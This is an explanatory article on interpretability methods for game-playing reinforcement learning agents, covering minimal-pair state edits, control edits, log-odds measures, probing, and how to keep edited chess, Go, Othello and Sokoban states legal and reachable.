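# Testing what game-playing agents respond to by editing the game state within the rules

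## Agents, states and features: the background

A state edit is a change that a researcher makes to the state of a game to find out what a game-playing agent responds to. For example, an agent in a maze might turn right at a junction when the goal is also to the right. It may be following the goal, or it may have learned simply to go right because the goal was on that side in every training maze. The agent would turn right in either case, so watching it at junctions like this one cannot show which explanation is correct. If the researcher moves the goal to the left, an agent that follows the goal should turn left, while one that has learned to go right should still turn right.

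Real agents do learn the wrong rule in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success and adjusts it to earn more reward. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. They also trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

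Scores alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment on the same game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that cycled at random through three rightward moves. Without that baseline, the trained agent could be mistaken for one that seeks the coin but isn't very good at reaching it.

Even after the goal is moved, an agent that runs past the coin might be heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two with another edit, a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time.

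The position of the goal is a feature, a property of the state that the agent is supposed to represent and use. The original maze and the maze with the moved goal form a minimal pair, two states that differ in one chosen respect and as little as possible otherwise. Moving the goal is a state edit because the researcher changes the game itself, and the agent's input then comes from the changed game in the normal way.

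### Policies, activations and probes

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the work described here the policy is a neural network, which takes in the state and gives each available action a probability. The last layer of the network produces one number $z_a$ for each action $a$ (a logit), and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

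An edit can shift these probabilities without changing which action is most likely, so counting changed moves misses some effects. The change in an action's log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, is a finer measure. Suppose the probability of turning right falls from 0.90 to 0.10 when the goal moves. The log odds go from 2.2 to −2.2, a change of −4.4. If the probability only falls to 0.85, the agent will still usually turn right, but the change of −0.46 shows that the goal's position had some effect.

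We compare log odds rather than probabilities because probabilities bunch up near zero and one. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.41 are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds against the action by eleven and the second by less than one and a half. In log odds, the changes are −2.40 and −0.36. With only two actions, the log odds of turning right are the difference between the two logits, which is convenient to trace back through the network.

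Activations are the numbers that a network computes between the input and the logits as it processes a state. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze network of the kind just described, with 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over an image). At one point about halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total, for a single picture of a maze. The researchers looked at these grids, which they call channels, with the cheese in different places and found eleven whose high values followed the cheese.

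Here, a network represents a feature if its activations carry information about the feature that someone could read off. It uses the feature if its action probabilities depend on that information. A network can represent a feature without using it. The network that Mini and colleagues studied has eleven channels that track the cheese, but in some mazes it still walks to the top right corner and leaves the cheese.

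Researchers usually find out what a network represents by using a probe, a small model trained to read a feature from the network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a probe for the board game Othello that learned to tell from a network's activations whether there was a black tile on the square e4. Such a success doesn't show that the network uses that information to choose its moves.

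Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to how researchers train the two models. They first train the network on its own task. They then train the probe to predict the feature, and this second step doesn't involve the network's output. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but not whether any later layer uses it. For example, the network of the agent that has learned to go right receives the whole picture of the maze, including the goal. A probe on an early layer could very likely find the goal with high accuracy, even though the agent would go right wherever the goal was.

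A probe can also mislead because it picks up a second property that tends to accompany the feature, or because it is flexible enough to memorise its training examples. A common check for memorising is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend this check in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks. They still treat probing as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening.

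The experiments that bear on this come from language models, and their results are mixed. In one that Belinkov reviews, researchers removed grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that properties probes could read very well did not necessarily matter much to the model's performance. In another study, researchers shifted the activations along the direction a probe had found for singular and plural, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. So models sometimes use a feature that a probe can read, but we can't tell from the probe's accuracy when they do.

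### From the state to the action, and where to intervene

Every move an agent makes comes at the end of a chain of causes, and then starts the next one:

$$\text{game state} \rightarrow \text{input} \rightarrow \text{activations} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{next game state}$$

The game state is everything the game program keeps track of, such as where the walls and the goal are. The program produces the agent's input from this state. In a video game, the input is usually an image made of pixels. In a board game, it is more often an encoding of the board, for example one grid that marks the white pawns, another that marks the white knights, and so on. The network computes activations from the input and action probabilities from the activations. The agent then takes an action, and the rules of the game produce the next state.

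*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) adds the agent's memory to the chain. This memory depends on the latest input and on the memory from the previous step. When the state is edited mid-game, an agent with memory still carries traces of the unedited state, whereas an agent without memory has only the new input to go on.

A researcher can break into the chain at three places.

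| Place | Example in the maze | What still runs as normal |
|---|---|---|
| State | Move the goal in the game program | The drawing of the picture, the whole network, the rest of the game |
| Input | Paint over the goal in the picture | The whole network; the goal stays where it was in the game |
| Activations | Overwrite the channels that track the goal | The layers after the edit; the game and the picture stay as they were |

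Edits to the input are common, largely because they need no access to the game program. Many saliency maps, coloured overlays meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network, are made by blurring or masking patches of pixels and recording how the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that the game would never produce such an image, so the network's response to it may not mean much. A change in pixels also need not correspond to any change in the game. Their survey of research on game-playing agents found 46 claims based on saliency maps, only three of which came with any additional or more direct experimental evidence. They proposed editing the game state instead and letting the game draw the image as usual.

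An edit meant to change one feature of a game state can easily change others too, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. An agent may also react to an edited state just because it is unusual, so careful experiments include a control edit that leaves the feature alone.

Two techniques are common for the third place, the activations. Activation patching replaces some activations in one run of the network with those from a run on another state, often the other half of a minimal pair. The original state in the pair is then called the clean state and the edited one the corrupted state. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Barez and colleagues give a caution about removing information that also applies to ablation. If behaviour stays the same afterwards, the network may still have been using the information, since it may hold a second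 copy elsewhere.

### Where the method comes from

Editing the game state follows the logic of a controlled experiment. Two things that always occur together in the data may have quite different effects. To find out, an experimenter sets one at random and leaves the other alone.

Déletang and colleagues applied this to agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the floor was either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor indicated which arm held the pill. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those agent A trained in, both agents chose the correct arm with a probability of about 0.99. The researchers then randomly switched the pill to the other arm and left the floor as it was. Agent B still found the pill with probability 0.996, but agent A had been following the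 floor, so its probability of going left when the pill was on the left dropped to 0.536, close to chance.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Take only the mazes with the pill on the left. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the agent goes left on the type of floor that went with a left-hand pill in agent A's training, and $q_2$ the chance that it goes left on the other type. As long as the researchers merely *observe* the agent in mazes like the training ones, the second floor never occurs with the pill on this side, and the chance of going left is

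$$1 \cdot q_1 + 0 \cdot q_2 = q_1.$$

Once they *put* the pill there without regard to the floor, each floor turns up half the time, and the chance becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_2.$$

For agent A, $q_1$ is close to one and $q_2$ is close to zero, so the chance falls from nearly one to about one half. For agent B, both are close to one, so the chance stays about the same. Déletang and colleagues use the general form of the second sum, called the adjustment formula.

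The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it first meant two words that differ in a single sound, like "pit" and "bit". Linguists also use pairs of sentences, such as "the letters on the desk are old" and the ungrammatical "the letters on the desk is old". Only the verb differs, so a preference for the first sentence must have to do with the verb. Language model researchers adopted this method before it was common for game-playing agents. Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2016 and 2018 as early systematic tests of whether language models capture syntactic structure.

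Researchers also needed a game program whose state they could set. This is trivial in chess, where anyone can type in a position, but it was an obstacle in video games. Most research on Atari games used the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets an agent play the original games but lets researchers alter very little about them. In Breakout, for instance, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a ball that gets through a gap clears many bricks from behind. People had claimed that agents learn to dig tunnels through the wall, but nobody could check this by giving an agent a wall with a nearly finished tunnel.

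Tosch, Clary and colleagues built Toybox for this purpose (*TOYBOX*, 2019). They rewrote three Atari games from scratch: Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state as data, change the data and resume play. Breakout runs at about 230,000 frames a second, compared with 52,000 in the older environment, though the gap shrinks to roughly two to one through the interface that most researchers use.

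The copies are not exact, because the source code of the originals is unavailable. To see how close they are, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three standard algorithms and compared scores between the two versions of each game. The agents ranked in roughly the same order in both versions of Breakout and of Amidar. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable, because Toybox has only the first level.

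An edit to the game state lasts only if the game's rules preserve it. Enemies in the original Amidar seem to move in fixed loops, probably read from a stored list of positions. If so, moving an enemy next to the player achieves nothing, because it will jump to the next position on the list a moment later. Toybox's rewrite of Amidar therefore offers other movement rules, including one under which enemies chase the player on sight.

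Déletang and colleagues' simulator can also rewind a game to an earlier step, change something and play on with the same random numbers. Any difference between the two continuations then comes from the edit rather than chance.

### The games

Chess is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each player starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds, which move in different ways, and wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. One feature discussed later is the pin. A piece is pinned when moving it out of the way would expose a more valuable piece behind it to attack. If the piece behind is the king, the rules forbid the move.

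In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines, and compete to surround territory. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of connected stones and remove it from the board by filling every empty point next to it. A single extra stone can decide whether a large group survives.

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, then turns the trapped discs over. Every move must trap at least one disc, so changing the colour of one disc can change which moves are legal.

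Sokoban is a puzzle for one player, who pushes boxes around a warehouse until each is on a marked square. The game rewards planning ahead because the player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck there, and the puzzle is lost.

A program builds each procedurally generated maze from a random number, so an agent can train on thousands of different layouts and cannot rely on memorised routes. The mazes in Langosco's and Mini's experiments come from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games in which the agent sees only the pixels of the screen. In the mazes, the agent is a mouse and its goal is the cheese.

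## How a pair of states tests a claim about a feature

To test the claim that an agent uses some feature, a researcher needs an edit whose result could go against the claim. Most behaviour has more than one plausible explanation, so the researcher has to list the rivals before looking for an edit. The steps are:

1. State the feature and the rival explanations of the agent's behaviour.
2. Find an edit after which these explanations predict different behaviour.
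3. Write down the predicted direction of the change before running the agent.
4. Add control edits, which change about as much of the state but leave the feature alone.
5. Repeat the test over many states.
6. Report the whole distribution of effects, including those in the wrong direction.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze. The goal is in the right-hand branch, and the agent goes right with probability 0.90. It may be following the goal, or it may have learned to go right wherever the goal is. It may also go right only in mazes that look familiar, so that any change makes it less likely to do so. The right-hand branch also contains a pebble, which is the same size as the goal and has no effect in the game.

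The researcher makes two edited copies of the maze. In one, the goal moves to the left-hand branch. In the other, the control, the pebble moves there instead and the goal stays where it was.

| Explanation | P(right) after the goal moves | P(right) after the pebble moves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the goal | Falls a lot | Stays near 0.90 |
| The agent always goes right | Stays near 0.90 | Stays near 0.90 |
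| Any change unsettles the agent | Falls | Falls by about as much |
| **Result** | **0.15** | **0.88** |

In log odds, the change after moving the goal is

$$\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85}-\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=-1.735-2.197=-3.932,$$

and the change after moving the pebble is

$$\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}-\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=1.992-2.197=-0.205.$$

Subtracting the control's effect from the goal's leaves about −3.73 in log odds. Moving the goal divided the odds of going right by 51, and moving the pebble divided them by about 1.2, which leaves a factor of about 42 for the goal itself. The subtraction assumes that the effects of the goal and the disturbance add up in log odds. This hardly matters when one effect is nineteen times the other, but it would if they were similar in size.

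The result fits only the first of the three explanations. However, an agent that goes left whenever a maze looks odd enough would produce the same numbers if a goal on the left looks odder than a pebble there. The researcher can check this by taking mazes with the goal on the left and moving it to the right. If the agent follows the goal, P(right) should rise.

The result from one maze could also be a fluke. Suppose the researcher repeats the test in 100 mazes and the average net effect is again about −3.7. The distribution matters too, because every maze could have an effect close to that average, or half could have an effect of −7.4 and the other half none. In the second case, the agent follows the goal only under some condition, and the researcher should use the next edits to find it.

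### Stating a claim that could fail

Claims about game-playing agents are often too vague for any edit to contradict them. In their survey, Atrey and colleagues came across a claim that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They could not see how anyone would show that to be false. They recommend a fixed template for claims based on saliency maps:

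> {concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

In Breakout, "the agent aims at tunnels" then becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it." This version can be proved wrong, because if the researcher moves the tunnel along the wall, the agent should start hitting the ball towards the new place.

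The template also works without saliency maps if the first slot names the feature that the researcher will edit. For the invented maze, the feature is the goal's location, the representation is of which branch holds the goal, and the behaviour is turning into that branch. The template has no slot for rival explanations, so the researcher has to add them. The researcher edits the feature and observes the behaviour, but has to infer the representation.

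### Finding an edit that separates the explanations

Rival explanations often remain possible because two features nearly always occur together in ordinary play. For example, Peli and Alex followed up on the cheese maze study by Mini and colleagues to find out what makes the mouse go for the cheese when the cheese is not on the way to the top right corner. They generated 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

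The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when it was close to the decision square. But "close" can mean few steps along the corridors or a short straight line through the walls, and the two distances were correlated at 0.886. The number of steps predicted the outcome correctly in 75.4% of mazes and the straight-line distance in 76.1%, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the same outcome. Statistics of this kind aren't enough to tell with much confidence which distance matters.

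To test whether the number of steps to the cheese matters apart from straight-line distance, a researcher can rearrange the walls to lengthen the path while keeping every straight-line distance the same. If only straight-line distance matters, the mouse should behave as before. Peli and Alex report that such edits reliably made the mouse less likely to step towards the cheese, so the number of steps has an effect of its own. The opposite edit, which changes the straight-line distance and keeps the number of steps, was harder to build and gave mixed results, so they are less sure that straight-line distance has a separate effect. They describe their experience with the path-lengthening edits as extensive but non-rigorous, and their experience with the straight-line edits as limited. They don't say how many edits worked in either case.

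Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind also advise, in general terms, choosing manipulations for which the rival hypotheses make different predictions. In their T-maze, they did this by placing the pill without regard to the floor. Agent B's success barely changed, but agent A, which followed the floor, now went left with a probability of only 0.536 when the pill was on the left.

Agent A went left about half the time, but so would an agent that had become confused and chose an arm at random. The researchers ruled this out with a further intervention in which they set the floor and left the pill to chance. Agent A's choice of arm then followed the floor, whereas an agent choosing at random would have gone left equally often on grass and on sand.

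Déletang and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 rollouts, or complete runs through the maze, and give no confidence intervals. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of a probability near one half is about 0.016. The gap between the two agents is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but 0.536 is only slightly more than two standard errors above one half.

In another of their experiments, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and has to turn left or right at the far end. It might keep the cue in its internal memory, or it might follow a different wall for each cue and then turn according to its position. Both methods lead to the correct arm, so the researchers couldn't tell from the agent's score which one it used. To find out, they pushed the agent to the opposite wall on its way down the corridor. If it relies on internal memory, it should still turn correctly,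 but if it relies on its position, it should turn the wrong way.

### Predicting before looking

People who have seen a result easily believe they expected it. To guard against this, the team that studied the cheese maze tried having each member write down predictions during the project. Their leader, who writes as TurnTrout, then invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, before the results came out, and promised to publish them whether or not they were impressive. The questions were specific. For example, readers had to give one probability that the mouse would take the cheese more often the closer the cheese was to the decision square in steps, and another for straight-line distance, with the other factors held constant.

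One reader who answered expected straight-line distance to matter and distance through the maze not to. The edits that lengthened the path count against the claim that distance through the maze doesn't matter. If the reader had predicted only that "distance" would matter, almost any result would have fitted.

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting from a change in behaviour and looking for an edited state that produces it. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define a counterfactual state as a minimal change to a state that makes the agent choose a different action. In Space Invaders, for example, they look for a frame similar to the original in which the agent would take another action. Such frames are useful for finding changes that might matter, and the researchers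 wanted to know whether they help non-experts spot a flawed agent. But because the method chooses a frame that changes the agent's action, that change can't also serve as evidence for an explanation. Testing an explanation would require forming a hypothesis from the frame and trying it on new states.

### What an edit changes besides the feature

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by whether they change only the pixels, the game state as well, or also the concepts the researcher is asking about.

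A *distortion* changes only the pixels. Blurring a patch of a Breakout screen is a distortion, since every brick is still in place in the game.

A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept of interest. If the researcher reflects the whole Breakout screen, so that the ball, the paddle and the bricks all swap sides, the tunnel is still there, in the same place relative to the ball and paddle. An agent that aims at tunnels should still aim at it.

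A *fat-hand* intervention changes more than the researcher intended. One example is teleporting the agent to a new position. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the player in Amidar avoids nearby enemies, and moves the player next to one. This also changes the player's distance to every other enemy and the paths open to the player. Moving the enemy instead would be a narrower edit, though it also changes where that enemy can go next.

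These classes depend on the question. Reflecting the screen preserves the tunnel but not which side it is on, so it would be the wrong edit for showing that an agent ignores left and right. The scheme also has no obvious place for the edit in the worked example, which intentionally changes the goal's location and little else. That edit would be a fat-hand intervention according to their table, because the pixels, the state and the concept all change, but not according to their written definition, because the change to the concept is intended. The written definition is more useful, and it makes fat-handedness a matter of degree. Even moving the goal changes the length of the path to it, unless the researcher chooses a square at the same distance.

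Control edits deal with part of this problem by showing how much the agent reacts to editing as such, but only if they resemble the main edit in the respects that might unsettle the agent. Moving a pebble is a fair control for an edit that puts a small object in a new place, but a poor one for an edit that shifts a wall, since that changes which routes are open. Using several control edits in each state lets the researcher compare the main effect with the spread of control effects rather than with a single number. To address an edit's side effects, the researcher can make the same intended change in several ways, for example by lengthening the path to the cheese with walls in different places. The side effects then differ from edit to edit, so an effect that appears every time is unlikely to be due to any one of them.

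Removing an object is awkward because something has to take its place. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) replaced diamonds with stone in scenes from Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Stone blocks the way as diamonds do, but they acknowledge that it is not a completely neutral replacement because the agent can mine it.

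### Repeating the test over many states

The Crafter study applied this kind of test to thousands of states. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. One of the hardest is collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues measured the agent's value estimate rather than its actions. This estimate is a second output of the network and predicts how much reward is still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The agent receives a list of symbols instead of a picture, and the researchers edited entries in this list. These edits change the agent's input, not the game state itself, but each entry stands for something definite in the game.

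The researchers wanted to know whether the agent's value estimate rises whenever a diamond is visible, because diamonds go with reward, or only when the agent can collect it. They took states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They predicted that the version with both would have the highest value. They left out 21 states in which the agent was carrying enough material to replace a removed pickaxe. The prediction held in 3,330 of the remaining 3,483 states, or 95.6%. If the four values had been in random order, it would have held in about 25%.

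Each of these states came from a different episode (one complete game). Consecutive states in a game are nearly identical, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one. However, every state came from an episode in which the agent went on to collect the diamond, which happened in about 35% of episodes. As Naderi and colleagues point out, the test therefore covers diamonds within immediate reach but not those seen at a distance.

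The version with both items would also get the highest value estimate if the estimate rose by one fixed amount for any diamond and another for any pickaxe. Ruling this out requires comparing how much the diamond raises the estimate with and without the pickaxe, which the success rate for the ordering doesn't show.

A success rate also counts a tiny difference in the right direction the same as a huge one. For a different achievement, eating a ripe plant, Naderi and colleagues also report the size of the difference. Changing the plant in front of the agent from ripe to unripe lowered the value estimate in 1,870 of 1,883 states, and the average difference was 0.652. That is a large part of the reward of 1 for eating the first plant. One would expect a difference of less than 1, because an unripe plant may ripen later.

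### Which outcome to measure

An edit can change an agent's most likely action, the probabilities of its actions, its value estimate, or the whole course of the game. The same edit can change some of these without changing others.

The most likely action is the easiest to interpret because it is what the agent would usually do, but it doesn't reflect the smaller effects that show up in log odds.

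The value estimate measures how good the agent's prospects are, which can change without changing the best action. Suppose the goal moves ten steps further down the right-hand branch of a maze. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, the value estimate should fall by about 10%, but the agent should still go right. In agents trained like the ones in Crafter and the cheese maze, training uses the value estimate to adjust the policy, but the policy alone then chooses the action. TurnTrout treated the match between the two as an open question, and asked readers how often the maze agent's most probable action would be the one leading to the highest value. Evidence that the value estimate responds to a diamond is therefore not yet evidence that the agent's actions do.

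The outcome of a whole trajectory, such as whether the agent reaches the goal, is a poor measure of a single edit's effect because chance errors accumulate over many steps, even though this outcome is often what people ultimately care about. If an agent takes the correct step with probability 0.95 and any wrong step counts as a failure, it succeeds on a five-step path with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and on a twenty-step path with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Someone comparing only these success rates could conclude that the agent is much less attracted to the longer path, although its preference at each step is the same.

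This is why Peli and Alex measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese when they lengthened the path. Comparing first moves also keeps the states a minimal pair, because once the agent acts differently in the two mazes, the states that follow differ in more than the edited feature. But a first move can also mislead, since an agent may set off in the wrong direction and then turn back. If the claim is about where the agent ends up, the researcher needs the trajectory as well, preferably over many runs and with paths of equal length.

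### What a result shows

If behaviour changes as predicted and the control edits have little effect, the agent is sensitive to what the researcher edited. This is a causal finding, which watching the agent could not have provided. But the finding is about the edit, and the researcher's name for the edit may not match what the agent responds to. In the worked example, the agent might follow the goal or anything yellow. Atrey and colleagues warn that an agent may divide up the game differently from the people who study it. Another pair of states, in which the goal changes colour but stays in the same place, would help distinguish these possibilities.

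The diamond test supports the claim that the value estimate is usually highest when a diamond and the right tool are both present, but it does not show how the network produces this behaviour. Naderi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the value function contains an implicit world model, by which they mean that it has learned how the game works well enough to predict the future. The diamond test does not establish this, because a network could learn that this combination tends to come just before a reward without being able to predict what happens next in the game.

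They also report a case with the opposite result. Stone requires a wood pickaxe, yet they found that the agent typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. They explain that the value estimate tends to fall as the agent collects more items, since fewer first-time rewards are left. This may be a flaw in the agent's estimates. Or the expected ordering may have been wrong, because an agent that has a wood pickaxe has often already collected its first stone and has nothing more to gain from another.

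The result is harder to interpret when the agent's behavior doesn't change. The agent may not use the feature, or a second cue may be enough by itself. If an arrow on the wall also points to the right-hand branch, an agent that follows either the goal or the arrow will keep going right when only the goal moves. The researcher would have to move the goal and remove the arrow to find out that the goal matters.

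Or the agent may already have been so certain that the edit could not change its choice. If the probability of going right falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the agent still goes right in nearly every run, but the log odds fall by 2.3, more than half the effect of moving the goal in the worked example. A researcher who can read the probabilities from the network can detect this change. With only a record of moves, it would take thousands of runs to notice the difference.

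Sometimes an edit has no effect on the agent's move because it didn't change the agent's input. Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's inventory between early and late states in 10,000 episodes, and in 100 of them the two inventories were identical, so the swap changed nothing. In a game where the agent sees only part of the map, an edit outside its view doesn't change the input either. Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should confirm that the inputs differ. It also helps to choose states in which the agent is fairly undecided, because a small influence can then change its move, though the result may not carry over to states in which it is sure.

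## Which edited states the rules allow

A change in an agent's behaviour is poor evidence that it responds to the edited feature if the rules of the game don't allow the edited state. Suppose a researcher moves a knight in a chess position and this leaves a king in a situation the rules don't allow. The agent may then pick a different move because of the king rather than the knight.

The rules can allow a state in several senses. The table lists five requirements, from weakest to strictest, each with a state that meets it but fails the next one.

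| Requirement | Meets it, but fails the next |
|---|---|
| The agent's input format can express the state | A chess position with two white kings |
| The state is legal | The chess starting position with a white bishop outside its own unmoved pawns |
| The state is reachable | A Sokoban puzzle with a box stuck in an unmarked corner |
| The task can still be completed | A maze with the cheese in the bottom left corner, for an agent trained with it at the top right |
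| The agent could plausibly have met the state in training | |

Which states the input format rules out depends on the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Its input uses a separate grid to mark the positions of each kind of piece of each colour. This format cannot express two white pawns on one square, but it can express two white kings, or a pawn and a knight on the same square. Other networks for chess and Othello receive a list of moves instead of a board. A list of legal moves always leads to a reachable state, but the researcher can't edit the board directly and has to look for different moves that lead to the desired position.

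The task must still be possible to complete after the edit. In a puzzle, this means that a solution still exists. In a two-player game, it means that the game isn't over and, for most experiments, that the researcher knows the best move.

Whether a state could plausibly have appeared in training depends on the kind of state it is, since even ordinary chess positions are usually new to the network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested Leela's network, which learned from games Leela played against itself, on puzzles from games on the website Lichess. They think the puzzles they focused on probably never occurred in training. The network still solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles from the same site.

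Some experiments deliberately break this last requirement. In the cheese maze, for example, separating the cheese from the corner means putting it outside the five-by-five area where it always was in training. The other four requirements are still worth meeting, so that the cheese's new position is the only unusual thing about the maze.

### Chess

A program can quickly test whether a chess position breaks the rules. Each player must have exactly one king, and the player who just moved cannot be in check, because the rules forbid ending a move with one's own king under attack. Edits can easily break the second rule. Suppose it is White's turn and a black pawn shields the black king from a white rook. Removing the pawn leaves Black in check on White's turn. Jenner and colleagues, who generated edited positions automatically, give this as an example of the positions they discarded.

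If it is Black's turn, removing the same pawn is legal, but it leaves Black in check, so most of Black's moves become illegal. An edit meant to test the effect of one pawn has changed nearly all the agent's options, which makes it a fat-hand intervention.

A player can have at most eight pawns, and none can stand on the first or last row. A pawn that reaches the last row must turn into another piece, usually a queen. Every extra piece therefore costs a pawn. If a player has $P$ pawns, $Q$ queens, $R$ rooks, $B$ bishops and $N$ knights, then

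$$\max(Q-1,0)+\max(R-2,0)+\max(B-2,0)+\max(N-2,0)\;\le\;8-P.$$

Adding a ninth pawn breaks this condition, and so does adding an eighth pawn for a player who has two queens.

Castling is a move in which the king and a rook move together, and a player may castle only if neither has moved. The board doesn't show whether they have, because a rook may have left its starting square and come back. The game program therefore stores castling rights separately. When an edit moves the king or a rook off its starting square, the researcher also has to cancel that castling right.

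A position can pass all these checks and still be unreachable. One example is the starting position with White's bishop moved from c1 to f4. The number of pieces is right and neither king is in check. But the bishop could not have left c1, because bishops move only diagonally and the white pawns on b2 and d2 block both diagonals. Those pawns have never moved, since pawns can't move backwards. The bishop can't be a promoted pawn either, because all eight white pawns are still on the board.

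An edit can also make a position unreachable because of pieces far from the edited square. A pawn changes column only when it captures, so if White has pawns on a2 and a3, one of them must have captured a black piece. If Black has fifteen pieces and the researcher adds a black pawn on the other side of the board, the new pawn breaks no rule where it stands, but Black now has all sixteen pieces, which makes White's pawns on a2 and a3 impossible.

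Automatic edits can produce positions that no real game could reach. Jenner and colleagues let an edit move any piece other than a pawn to any empty square. In a real game, a bishop always stays on squares of one colour, but such an edit can put it on the other colour and leave a player with two bishops on the same colour. That position is unreachable if the player still has all eight pawns. They describe discarding illegal positions but don't mention a test for unreachable ones.

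Proving that a position is reachable requires finding a game that leads to it. A researcher can guarantee reachability by starting from a real game, going back a few moves and continuing with different legal moves, but the new position will usually differ from the original in more than one way.

### Go and Othello

In Go, the empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and in a legal state every group has at least one. Removing a stone never breaks this rule, because the emptied point becomes a liberty for every group next to it, including any pieces left of the stone's own group. Adding a stone can break the rule by filling a group's last liberty. The researcher can play the added stone as a move, so that the game program removes captured stones, but then the edit may change many points.

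In Go, unlike chess, every arrangement of stones that passes this inspection is also reachable, as long as players may pass. Black can place all the black stones while White passes, and then White can place all the white stones while Black passes. No capture happens along the way, because each intermediate position is the final one with some stones removed, and removing stones never takes a group's last liberty. One more pass changes whose turn it is, if necessary.

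A reachable position can still be unlike any the agent saw in training. For example, a board with forty black stones and no white ones is reachable, but it would never come up in the sensible games an agent might be trained on.

The ko rule is harder to handle. It forbids a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if that would restore the previous position, so two boards with identical stones can allow different moves depending on the last move. The game program stores the forbidden point, and after an edit the researcher has to check whether the ban still applies. Some versions of the rules forbid repeating any earlier position, which makes the legal moves depend on the whole game.

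Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Every move adds one disc, and discs never leave the board. A player passes only when they have no legal move. If nobody has passed, Black moves when the number of discs is even and White when it is odd. Adding or removing one disc therefore makes it the wrong player's turn, unless the researcher also changes whose turn it is or can show that a player had to pass.

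Turning over a disc avoids this problem because it leaves the number of discs the same, but it can still produce an unreachable state. After Black's first move, the board always has four black discs and one white, because the move adds a black disc and turns over exactly one white disc. If the researcher then turns one of the black discs white, there are still five discs and it is still White's turn, but no game of Othello has three black discs and two white ones at that point.

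### Sokoban

In a standard Sokoban puzzle, there is one player, no two objects occupy the same square, and there are as many boxes as marked squares. Removing a box breaks the last rule. The puzzle may still be solvable if the game program ends it when every box is on a marked square, but not if the program requires a box on every marked square.

A deadlock is a state from which the player can no longer solve the puzzle. Some deadlocks are easy to detect, such as a box in an unmarked corner. A box against the top wall can only slide left and right, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it down. If an edit moves the only marked square out of the top row, a box in that row makes the puzzle unsolvable. Four boxes in a two-by-two block can't move, so the puzzle is unsolvable unless all four are on marked squares.

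In other deadlocks, several boxes block one another in ways no short list of patterns covers, so the researcher should run a solver, a program that searches through possible sequences of pushes. The solver can find a solution, prove that there is none, or run out of time. Discarding the puzzles on which it runs out of time avoids keeping illegal ones, but the remaining puzzles will be easier than average.

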